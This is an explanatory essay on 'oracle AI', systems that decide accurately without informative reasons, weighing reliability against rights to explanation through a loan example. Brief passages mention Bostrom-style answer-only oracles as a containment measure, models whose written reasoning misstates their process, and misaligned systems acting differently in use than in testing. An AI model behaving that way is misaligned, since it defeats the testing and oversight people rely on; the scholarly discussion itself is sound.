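# Oracle AI: accurate decisions without informative reasons, and the incentives that produce them

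## What an oracle AI is

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system whose decisions are reliably correct but come without informative reasons. The name recalls ancient oracles, who gave prophecies without arguments for them. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu point out in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that large models whose workings people cannot easily follow now make important decisions in finance, medicine and public policy. People disagree about whether proven accuracy is reason enough to rely on an oracle AI, why firms would build one, and whether laws that demand explanations help.

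An oracle AI makes decisions, is reliable, and gives no informative reasons. For example, a lender might train a model on its past loans. The model reads an application and returns only "yes" or "no". The lender grants or refuses the loan accordingly, and the applicant learns only the answer. The model is correct for 95 of every 100 applicants, where a correct answer is "yes" for someone who will repay and "no" for someone who will not.

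A system makes a decision when its output determines what happens, or when people act on the output as it stands, so a prediction can count as a decision. Babic and colleagues discuss a model that allocates scarce donor organs, which is already a decision. They also discuss a model that estimates when a patient will die. That estimate becomes a decision if a hospital moves patients to palliative care because of it.

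Reliability means a high rate of correct decisions over a particular range of cases. A model with a good record on salaried applicants may have no record on the self-employed. The lender also has weaker evidence about the people it refuses, because it never sees whether they would have repaid. And the overall rate doesn't show how the errors are divided between acceptances and refusals. Suppose the model accepts 80 of 100 applicants and refuses 20, 2 of those accepted default, and 3 of those refused would have repaid. The model is right about 95 people, but 15 per cent of its refusals are wrong, and a refusal without reasons doesn't help anyone identify which ones.

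The third condition needs the most explaining, because a system can produce a good many true statements about its decisions and still meet it.

### Two meanings of the name

Writers on AI safety use "oracle AI" in a different sense. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on an online forum, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The restriction was meant to limit what a machine far more intelligent than people could do if its goals were flawed. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to grant their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on their own goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, counts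 even a pocket calculator as a narrow example of an oracle. The usage is still current. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses whether anyone could build such an oracle and keep it isolated.

Calling Bostrom's idea "answer-only AI" is plainer and distinguishes it from oracle AI as this report uses the term. An answer-only AI is limited in what it does, but not necessarily in how much it explains. A user could ask it for a loan decision and then for ten pages of reasons. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two answer-only designs, which show that limiting what an AI does and limiting how much it explains are separate choices. The "counterfactual Oracle" chooses each answer as if it expected nobody to read it. The "low-bandwidth Oracle" can transmit only a limited amount of information, so its answers are terse. If the lender's model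 paid money directly into an applicant's account, it would no longer be answer-only, but it would still be an oracle AI.

The sense of "oracle AI" that fits the lender's model developed through usage, and no single author defined it. Its nearest ancestor may be the oracle of computability theory, which a commenter on GreaterWrong's *Oracle* page describes as a black box that instantly computes a function, possibly one that no ordinary computer could. In *Intellectual Debt*, a chapter that began as a 2019 essay, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) compares the output of machine learning to the answers of a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, "except they appear to be consistently right". The chapter's summary uses the term "oracle AI" for a system that people trust whether or not they can audit it.

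Scientists use the word in much the same way. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, call AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, "a black box – an oracle". Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, come closest to a formal definition, describing oracles as black-box algorithms that give accurate predictions of empirical data. Extending this definition from predictions to decisions about people adds a decision subject, who did not choose the system and has to live with its answer.

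### Kinds of reason

A loan applicant who asks why she was refused can get different kinds of true answer. A causal explanation describes how the system reached its output. For example, the model may have given heavy weight to her three changes of address in two years. A justifying reason is a consideration that makes the decision correct, such as the fact that her monthly debts exceed her monthly income, so she could not repay. Both may be true of the same refusal, which would be correct even if the model never compared her debts with her income.

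Babic and colleagues use terms from moral philosophy for this distinction, "motivating" and "normative" reasons. Their example is a man who donates blood because he wants to find out whether he has a contagious disease. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since a doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk. In law, often only the justification matters. In their account of American appeals, a higher court considers whether the reasons in a trial judge's opinion are sound, and does not normally try to discover what actually motivated the judge.

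A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces after the decision by approximating the model. One well-known method, LIME, can be applied to Steve, a refused loan applicant in the same paper. LIME uses the complex model and Steve's data to build a much simpler model, a weighted sum of factors such as income and debt, which would also have refused him. The weights supply Steve's explanation, for instance that he would have got the loan had his income been some percentage higher. Stacey, another applicant, would get different weights because the simple model approximates the complex one only for cases close to Steve's, just as a straight line can follow a curve closely near the point where they touch but not everywhere.

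SHAP, the other leading method, uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice orders first, the ride costs 10 dollars and Bob's joining adds 10. If Bob orders first, it costs 15 and Alice's joining adds 5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50 of the 20-dollar fare. SHAP treats income, debt and the other inputs as the passengers and the model's output as the fare. The result is one way of adding up the factors to reach the output, but it doesn't show the steps the model took to get there.

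Faithfulness concerns whether an explanation matches those steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's own. A simple rule could agree with the lender's model on every applicant so far but reach its answers through different steps, so it couldn't be relied on to predict the model's decision about an unusual applicant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that when language models write out their reasoning, these accounts also do not reliably describe the process behind the output. A system that gives fluent reasons may therefore still be an oracle.

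### When a reason informs

A reason is informative only if it lets its recipient do something that the decision alone does not: find an error, contest the decision, improve her position or predict the next case. "Your score was too low" is true of many refusals, and it is a minimal causal explanation, because the program did compare a score with a threshold. It is still uninformative, because the applicant could have worked that out from the refusal itself.

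"Your file shows a missed payment in March" is an informative reason because an applicant who paid in March learns that the file is wrong and can challenge it with the lender or in court. "We refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income" is also informative because it gives the applicant a target to reach before she applies again and helps her predict what the lender will tell her brother. A reason can be informative without serving all these purposes, and one that helps with errors may be useless for planning.

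In the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1996) describes a forecast of wind tomorrow that may rest on a nearby area of high pressure or on a more distant hurricane. The prediction is the same either way, but Deutsch would take more precautions if the reason were the hurricane. Knowing the reasons also helps a listener judge how far to trust the forecast and work out what it means for her own town.

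A more detailed explanation is not always more informative. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every neural network has at least one complete explanation, a record of the whole computation on a given input, which amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. This record is typically neither concise nor illuminating, and an applicant who received it could do nothing with it. They make a similar point about zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that convinces someone that a statement is true without giving any insight into why. A lender could in principle convince every applicant that it had run its model correctly without helping any of them understand the reasons for its decision.

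Whether a system is an oracle depends on who receives the reason. An engineer with the right tools might find a fault in a record that means nothing to the applicant. The same system can therefore be an oracle to the person it decides about but not to the people who run it.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it works. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. They come from deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical training among the people affected, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself.

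Different kinds of opacity call for different remedies. If the lender's model is a short table of points kept as a trade secret, publishing the table would end the opacity. If the lender publishes its program code, most applicants would still need training or an interpreter, because they cannot read code. If the model is a large neural network, neither disclosure nor training is enough, because the lender's own engineers cannot follow it. Zittrain compares this to stage magic, except that no magician knows the secret. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that engineers have every number in the network to full precision, and can change any of them and rerun the computation exactly. But the engineers lack a description at a level that would let them see why the network treats new cases as it does.

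Opacity and the lack of informative reasons often go together, but either can occur alone. If a lender uses a ten-line scorecard but tells applicants only yes or no, the scorecard is an oracle from the applicants' point of view. A lender that uses an opaque neural network may still be able to tell an applicant, truthfully, that her file contains someone else's default.

### The perfect predictor

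Deutsch imagines an extreme case in which an extraterrestrial scientist leaves an "oracle" on Earth. It can predict the outcome of any possible experiment without error, but it provides no explanations. He uses this case to argue against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only an instrument for making predictions. If instrumentalists were right, people who owned the oracle would have no use for theories except as entertainment.

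Deutsch then asks how anyone would use the oracle to build a spaceship. The owners could describe a design and a test flight, and the oracle would predict how the flight would go, but it could not supply the design. If it predicted an explosion on takeoff, they would have to work out how to prevent one themselves, which would require understanding how the ship was supposed to work. On this account, the oracle removes the need for experiments but not for theories. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives the result of any experiment people carry out but never a reason. The story is meant to show that even perfect prediction is no substitute for explanation, in practical work as much as in pure science.

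Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment, the products of every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They argue that it would revolutionise science and technology, but that scientists would still want to grasp how the predictions come about. They take their test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. By that test, chemists would not understand a computer's discovery of the best battery material yet if they could not use the principles behind it elsewhere.

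The conclusion here is about the aims of science, which include both understanding and prediction, and is more modest than Deutsch's claim about usefulness. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, allowing that accurate prediction without understanding might be fine for engineering but not for basic science. Deutsch uses his spaceship example to argue that it would not be fine for engineering either.

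Some scientists accept an oracle's opacity, make no effort to reduce it, and value accurate predictions over knowing how the system links inputs to outputs. Kaiser and colleagues call this attitude the "oracular epistemic perspective." People treat ordinary software this way all the time. For example, a program can compute a factorial (the product of all whole numbers up to a given one) by either of two standard procedures, and a scientist who needs the answer has no reason to care which. Kaiser and colleagues think the attitude is useful for finding patterns that would otherwise stay hidden in large bodies of data, but they warn that such patterns are only statistical associations.

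Kaiser and colleagues contrast the oracle attitude with two others. Some researchers try to make the system understandable, either by building models that people can follow from the start or by explaining opaque ones afterwards. Others would leave the system opaque but ask it for a mathematical theory instead of a prediction. Kaiser and colleagues call this second attitude "Galilean", after Galileo's practice of stating theories in mathematics. A system that produced such a theory could be as opaque as AlphaFold, but it would not be an oracle AI, because scientists could check the theory, find its mistakes and apply it to new cases themselves.

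## The view that proven accuracy is enough

A lender whose model judges 95 of every 100 applicants correctly could defend the model by citing that record. On this view, a good enough record justifies acting on the next answer, even if nobody can say what the answer is based on. The best support for this view comes from medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain.

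### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that opaque decisions are already routine in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. A randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets a treatment, can show that a drug works without showing why.

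London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know enough about materials and loads to explain why a bridge will stand, and their explanations are usually right. Medical theories are much less dependable. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They had more cancer and more deaths than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London concludes that where causal knowledge is this incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is simpler can harm patients.

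The comparison with drugs holds only in part. A patient on lithium may not know how it works, but her doctor can tell her that she has bipolar disorder and that lithium has helped other people who have it. This justifying reason is informative because she can ask another doctor to check the diagnosis. An oracle AI that returned only the word "lithium" would give her no such reason. London's partial answer is that doctors constantly judge whether a trial result applies to a patient who is older or sicker than the people in the trial, and they often cannot say what those judgements rest on.

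It also matters whether a doctor checks the system's answers before the hospital acts on them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. An oracle AI belongs to the autonomous group if a hospital acts on its answers without this check.

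### Reliable processes

Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, generalizes the medical point. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a bus coming is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. Another good cup is more likely tomorrow if today's came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine made it by luck.

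In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. A simulation can involve far more steps than a person could check. If a justified belief in its results required checking every step, nobody could have one. Durán and Formanek hold that a belief in a result is justified if a reliable simulation produced it, and they look for signs of reliability outside the computation.

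They accept four such indicators:

- Verification and validation: verification checks that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis: researchers build different models of the same thing and see whether the results agree. Two epidemic simulations for Italy, one following individuals and the other following populations linked by travel, agreed closely on when an epidemic would peak. They differed by 5 to 10 per cent on how many people it would affect.
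- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which shows which programming methods have worked before.
- Expert knowledge, both in choosing the program's assumptions and in judging which results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge on its own as weak evidence, and verification and validation as stronger evidence. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a further indicator for people who work with AI: whether the person and the system do better together than either does alone.

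Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI. They argue that adding a second program to explain the first only moves the problem to the second, because users then need grounds for believing it. If those grounds must be an explanation, users need a third program. They still count transparency as one possible indicator of reliability, but deny that it is sufficient.

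A system's reliability can justify believing its prediction, but it doesn't settle how to act on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction but disagree about which risk to take. An oracle AI that returns a decision has such a choice built into it. When a lender's model rejects an applicant, the decision depends partly on how many good applicants the lender is willing to refuse to avoid one default, and accuracy tests can't show whether that number is right.

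In later work, the theory requires more than accuracy. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, groups the indicators into technical performance, fit with scientific practice, and acceptance by research communities after debate and replication. A case from 2016 shows why fit with scientific practice is needed. The computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted by courts or wanted by police from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, as expected if the original result was more than an accident of the method.

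Durán nevertheless calls the network unreliable. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and a face is no evidence of either, however well the network sorts photographs. Someone who thinks that proven accuracy is enough could also call it unreliable, but for a different reason. If the two groups of photographs came from different sources, the network might have learned to tell the sources apart, and its accuracy on strangers in the street would be unproven. If the network went on succeeding with new faces for years, this person would then accept it, while Durán would still object that it doesn't fit what is known about crime. That objection is a demand for reasons too, although it concerns the system as a whole and not each decision.

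### Norman the clairvoyant

The standard objection to reliabilism comes from a story that the philosopher Laurence BonJour published in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but has no evidence that he has this power or that it is even possible. One day he finds himself believing that the president is in New York City. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it. Simple reliabilism implies that the belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it is irrational because, from Norman's perspective, it is no better than a hunch.

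Goldman replied that a reliable source does not justify a belief if the person's other evidence should make him doubt the source. Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed some sign of it by now, such as earlier visions that turned out to be true. He has noticed none, so he should give up the belief. This reply lets reliabilism handle the case, but it makes justification depend partly on Norman's own evidence, which the simple version of the theory did not.

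The user of a tested oracle is in a better position than Norman. If Norman wrote down his visions for a year and checked them against the newspapers, he would have ordinary evidence for believing the next one, though he still wouldn't know how he did it. Similarly, Durán and Formanek allow a researcher to rely on a program she cannot follow, but if she thinks a particular test shows it is reliable, she must be able to give reasons for trusting the test. They concede they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* also holds that people cannot simply assume a system's results are correct when an error could have serious moral or legal consequences.

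The lender has the test results, so it can meet this requirement. An applicant who has never seen them is closer to the original Norman, since the model may be reliable but she has no evidence that it is. Under the reply to BonJour, the lender therefore has grounds for belief, but the applicant has none unless the lender publishes the results or someone she has reason to trust vouches for them.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that even a doctor who has evidence that an AI system works reliably lacks knowledge, because from his perspective his belief could easily be false. A defender of the oracle can accept this, since doctors often have to act on well-supported beliefs that fall short of knowledge, and the argument from medicine requires only such beliefs.

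### Trusting the testers

Few users can test an oracle themselves, so most depend on other people's word. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that this is a special problem for opaque AI. Scientists accept one another's results because they trust the colleagues who produced them to understand the work and answer for it. If nobody understands what a neural network learned in training, scientists have no one to trust in this way.

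Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that people can reasonably rely on an opaque system if it is reliable, even if they don't trust someone who understands it. The paper's example is the protein program AlphaFold2, which scientists reasonably rely on although its inner workings are opaque. Empirical tests must have compellingly established the system's reliability for the context in question, and trustworthy researchers must have carried out those tests properly. People therefore still have to trust the testers, but the testers can be competent without knowing how the system works.

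AlphaFold2 is a good example for this argument because its main test was unusually rigorous. In a contest called CASP, the organisers give each team the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published. Independent assessors then compare the teams' predictions with the measured shapes. AlphaFold2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. Few systems that make decisions about people are independently tested against correct answers that no participant has seen.

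Scientists have behaved as if results were enough. *Scientific slop* puts AlphaFold's citations at nearly 50,000 and concludes that researchers valued the result over the process. Wide use is evidence that a tool is helpful, but it doesn't settle whether its users are justified. *Starting at Go* gives the historical parallels of X-rays, which transformed medicine long before quantum mechanics explained them, and Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of the planets before Newton found the principles behind them. But the article adds that Kepler's laws reached their full power only through Newton's principles.

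*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) defends AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge, and so accepts that such knowledge can be strongly opaque. But it still requires predictions to be derivable from established scientific principles. That requirement is at least plausible for protein folding, which obeys known physics. Loan default has no comparable theory, so a lender's model could hardly meet the requirement.

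Some philosophers would speak of trusting the system itself, not just relying on it. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron thinks people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound inductive grounds, while Fan thinks opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. The dispute doesn't affect Ortmann's argument, which concerns only reliance.

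### The double standard

Koskinen's demand for understanding may also be too strict. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that scientists' minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to signs on the scan, her training and her past accuracy, but she cannot list everything that influenced her. If opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust her. In addition to accuracy, Peters asks developers for monitoring, expert involvement and sufficiently faithful post-hoc explanations.

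In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues used the comparison with people to argue more generally that critics of AI apply a double standard. Human choices often rest on intuition and personal impressions, and people are often wrong about their own motives and believe the reasons they give afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is unfair to demand a complete causal account from a machine when a person is allowed to give an ordinary reason.

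Much of the support for this argument comes from experiments on "choice blindness". Johansson and colleagues showed people pictures of two faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the picture they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch, and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. A loan officer who explains a refusal might also be sincerely giving reasons that did not lead to the decision.

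Taken strictly, the argument supports holding the oracle and the loan officer to equal standards, and an oracle that gives no reasons would still offer less than the loan officer does. A defender of the oracle must also claim that reasons invented after a decision are worth so little that nobody loses much without them.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) rejects that addition. When people state a reason, they commit themselves to acting on it, and others criticise them if they don't. In follow-up studies of choice blindness, participants who saw the same faces again tended to choose the one they had been tricked into defending. In a similar experiment on political opinions, many participants defended the opposite of the view they had first expressed and still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. The reasons these people gave were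 false accounts of their original choices but became a fair guide to their later behaviour.

If a loan officer tells an applicant that he refused her because her debts exceed 40 per cent of her income, she can expect him to treat her differently once they fall below that level, and complain if he doesn't. When LIME or a similar method explains a model's refusal, nothing makes the model's later decisions conform to that explanation. Peters concludes that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines. Machines could still be more accurate overall.

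The evidence comes from people judging faces and policies, so it is uncertain how far it applies to an official who decides thousands of cases. Peters also compares one person with one AI system and leaves aside arrangements that combine the two. An explanation of a refusal doesn't bind the model's later decisions, but a lender could make that commitment itself by promising a loan to any refused applicant who later meets the condition in her refusal letter.

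### Reasons that rules cannot produce

Legislators have tried to make explanation compulsory. A 2022 Canadian bill, for example, would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that such rules promise reasons but the leading methods can produce only post-hoc approximations. They describe these methods as "insincere-by-design" because the explanations they produce need not be faithful to the model.

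Babic and Cohen fault these explanations for being not unique, not sincere, and given after the fact. Because they are not unique, they are poor guides to action. Suppose that among applicants like Steve, those with low incomes also tend to have high debts. One simple model might imitate the lender's model well by relying mostly on income, and another might do equally well by relying mostly on debt. If Steve receives the explanation based on income and spends a year raising his, he may find that only his debts mattered. Because the explanations may not name the factors that led to the decision, they also do little to help a reviewer check it or to show whether anyone deserves blame.

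Peters (2024) is more hopeful about checking explanations, because developers can compare several explanation methods, or hide the factors named in an explanation and see whether the model's performance falls. No single method is foolproof, but agreement between several is evidence that the model really uses the factors named. These checks take expertise and access to the model, so they are more useful to a developer than to Steve.

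Even if Babic and Cohen are right, their argument shows only that bad explanations are no substitute for good ones. They favour an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, where it is appropriate, and they want lawmakers to address any resulting loss of accuracy openly. Their argument supports using an oracle only where an interpretable model would lose too much accuracy.

### What the view needs

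A system's test record is a reason to trust its next decision only if the test cases resemble the cases in which people will use it. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma could have died.

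London argues from this case that developers should test a system for the exact decision it will make, though many people treat the case as an argument for interpretable models. More old records would not have exposed the danger, because the patients in them would have received the same intensive care. London therefore also asks for prospective trials, which compare new patients' outcomes under the system with outcomes under ordinary care.

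The test also has to be large enough to reveal the errors that matter. A system with an error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no errors in n independent cases. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. A perfect score on 1,000 cases is therefore compatible with about 3 errors per 1,000, or 3,000 in a million decisions. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, tolerates occasional errors if a system is reliable overall. In a criminal trial, one of those errors could send an innocent person to prison. Durán credits the philosopher Paul Humphreys with the worry that errors too rare to affect the statistics may still be too serious to accept.

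Proving accuracy also requires observing outcomes, and a lender cannot observe whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It could estimate how many would have by lending to some of them at random. If 15 per cent of refusals are wrong, as in the earlier example, then of 200 refused applicants given loans, about 30 would repay and about 170 would default. A lender may decide that this costs too much, but then it has not proved that its refusals are accurate. For a system that allocates donor organs, the experiment would mean giving organs to patients whom the system had ranked lower.

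Finally, the system must behave in use as it did in the test, which a misaligned system might not do, and its surroundings must not change too much. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in a New York hospital and one in Copenhagen. Conditions can also change within a single institution, so a lender that tested its model when nearly everyone had a job does not yet know how accurate it will be in a recession.

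## The view that accurate decisions still need reasons

Suppose the lender has met every requirement of the case for accuracy: it has tested its model on the right kinds of applicant, lent to some of the people the model would have refused, and confirmed that 95 of every 100 answers are correct. Several philosophers hold that the lender still needs reasons for its decisions. Some of their arguments are about consequences: reasons may reduce wrong decisions, help people understand the world, or guard against a system that behaves well only during tests. Other arguments are about what the lender owes its applicants, and would apply even if every decision were correct.

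### Errors after review

Defenders of opaque systems usually point to their results. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, agrees that results matter but argues that the most accurate model does not always give the best ones. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the decision with the system's advice. A loan officer may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and someone may or may not notice and correct the mistake later.

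A simple formula shows how these things combine. Suppose a system errs at rate e on yes-or-no decisions, and a reviewer who reads its reasons can overturn it. The reasons expose a share d of the errors, which the reviewer corrects, so errors remain at a rate of e(1 − d). The reasons also lead the reviewer to overturn a share f of the correct decisions, which adds new errors at a rate of f(1 − e). The final error rate is:

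e(1 − d) + f(1 − e)

The table applies this to 10,000 loan applicants. The oracle errs on 5 per cent of them. The other system gives reasons but errs on 8 per cent, so it is 3 percentage points less accurate.

| Arrangement | Errors before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Correct decisions overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, no review | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| System with reasons, d = 60%, f = 1% | 800 | 320 | 92 | 412 |
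| System with reasons, d = 60%, f = 3% | 800 | 320 | 276 | 596 |
| Oracle, reviewer overturns one answer in ten at random | 500 | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |

The less accurate system beats the unreviewed oracle if the reviewer rarely overturns a correct decision, but loses to it if f rises above about 2 per cent. Small changes in f matter so much because correct decisions far outnumber errors. Adding reasons to a given system reduces its final errors only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, so a more accurate system is harder for a reviewer to improve. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. The threshold rises to 19 times at 95 per cent accuracy and 99 times at 99 per cent.

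The last row is closest to Buijsman's worry. A loan officer who sees only "yes" or "no" has little basis for deciding when to overrule the model, and overruling it at random nearly triples the errors. Reasons could help her by lowering f as well as by raising d. In the experiments Buijsman cites, common explanation methods made little difference, but a few explanations designed for the task did help.

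Applicants can find errors too. They may object that the lender has the wrong data, lacks a relevant fact, or reasoned badly from undisputed facts. An applicant can spot wrong data in a copy of her file, but she can't dispute the reasoning unless she knows what it was. Henin and Le Métayer have proposed letting applicants suggest a different decision rule, which the lender would test against its own. Buijsman replies that nobody is sure where an opaque model's line between acceptance and refusal lies, so it is hard to show how the new rule differs or why it would be better.

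Objections from applicants correct only wrongful refusals. In the earlier example, the lender refuses 20 of 100 applicants, 3 of whom would have repaid. Those 3 have a motive to object, but the 2 borrowers who will default do not. If 2 of the 3 use the lender's reasons to get their refusals reversed, the lender makes 3 errors instead of 5. Some of the 17 people it rightly refused will also object, and if 2 of them succeed, the total returns to 5.

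Reasons may also help developers prevent the next error. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. The cause is easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but most errors are subtler. Buijsman admits that expecting targeted repairs may be wishful thinking, because engineers can do little to a neural network except retrain it on different data. They can often do that without knowing why it failed.

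A defender of the oracle can accept nearly all of this. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results after people have misused it and failed to correct it, its results are no reason to reject it. The prospective trials that London wants would settle the question case by case, because they measure what happens to patients and so capture the effects of doctors' mistakes in using the system. The argument from outcomes is therefore a good reason to test the system together with its users, but it supports explanations only where they lower the final error rate.

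### What institutions owe the people they decide about

A person can have a complaint about a correct decision. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers so that the city could fire the worst ones. The model was complex, its details were a trade secret, and the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Evidence that the model rated most teachers correctly would not have answered her question.

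Vredenburgh (2022) uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have a moral right to explanations. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. Such a right must protect a widespread and important interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose a burden that is tolerable to everyone.

The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to tell decision-makers what matters to you, including when they are writing the rules, to plan around existing rules, and to hold someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. These abilities depend on one another, since it makes little sense to spend two years qualifying for something if nobody will correct a mistake at the end. Kafka's Josef K. has none of them. The authorities arrest him and finally execute him without ever telling him the charge.

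Vredenburgh limits the right to explanation to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. These include private firms that distribute important goods, so a bank that controls access to credit would probably qualify. The explanation must cover both the institution's rules and their justification. An applicant who learns that her debts must not exceed 40 per cent of her income would also need to know why the lender chose that figure.

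Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the people they decide about. Lazar defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret, informs decisions in the United States about whether to detain people before trial. People used to be able to influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that owns COMPAS could do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

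Lazar argues that good results alone do not normally make such power permissible. Those who hold it must also follow known rules, answer for breaking them, and have the community's authorisation. Citizens must be able to tell whether these conditions are met, which Lazar calls a publicity requirement. A state could use its power well and still fail this requirement if it acted so secretly that no citizen could check.

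Some of this checking does not require explanations. Buijsman reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that outcome statistics are enough to reveal discrimination. A lender could also publish what its model is meant to achieve, how often it errs and for whom. That would let citizens object to the system as a whole, but a refused applicant would still not know why the lender refused her.

An opaque system may also be unable to provide what these arguments demand. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, starts from the idea that people explain an event by naming something that made a difference to it. If a bank tells an applicant that her lack of loan history made the difference, she knows what to change. She may still want to know why loan history counts, because she needs the reason to judge whether the rule is fair. Loan history might be evidence that someone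 uses credit responsibly, or it might merely be more common among the well-off, in which case the bank is entrenching an existing inequality.

Taylor sees three obstacles to demanding reasons from a model. If the model is complex, it may be impossible to find out what made the difference to its decision. Asking for its reasons may not even make sense, any more than asking a cloud why it rained. And even if the demand does make sense, meeting it would require far more openness than anyone ever expected of actuaries or bank managers. Taylor therefore recommends judging opaque systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to object to it, however it works.

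The first two obstacles weaken the right to explanation less than they seem to. They concern what people can extract from an opaque model, but the lender chose that model and could use a scorecard instead. If a right to explanation exists and opaque models cannot satisfy it, the lender has a reason not to use them for these decisions. The lender can also disclose its reasons for adopting the model and choosing its data, where it has kept them secret. Taylor's third obstacle is more serious, because the right must not impose too great a burden, and that burden includes any accuracy the lender gives up. Still, information about outcomes cannot fully replace explanations. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well such information can protect individual autonomy, and a table of refusals by income group doesn't tell applicants how to get a loan.

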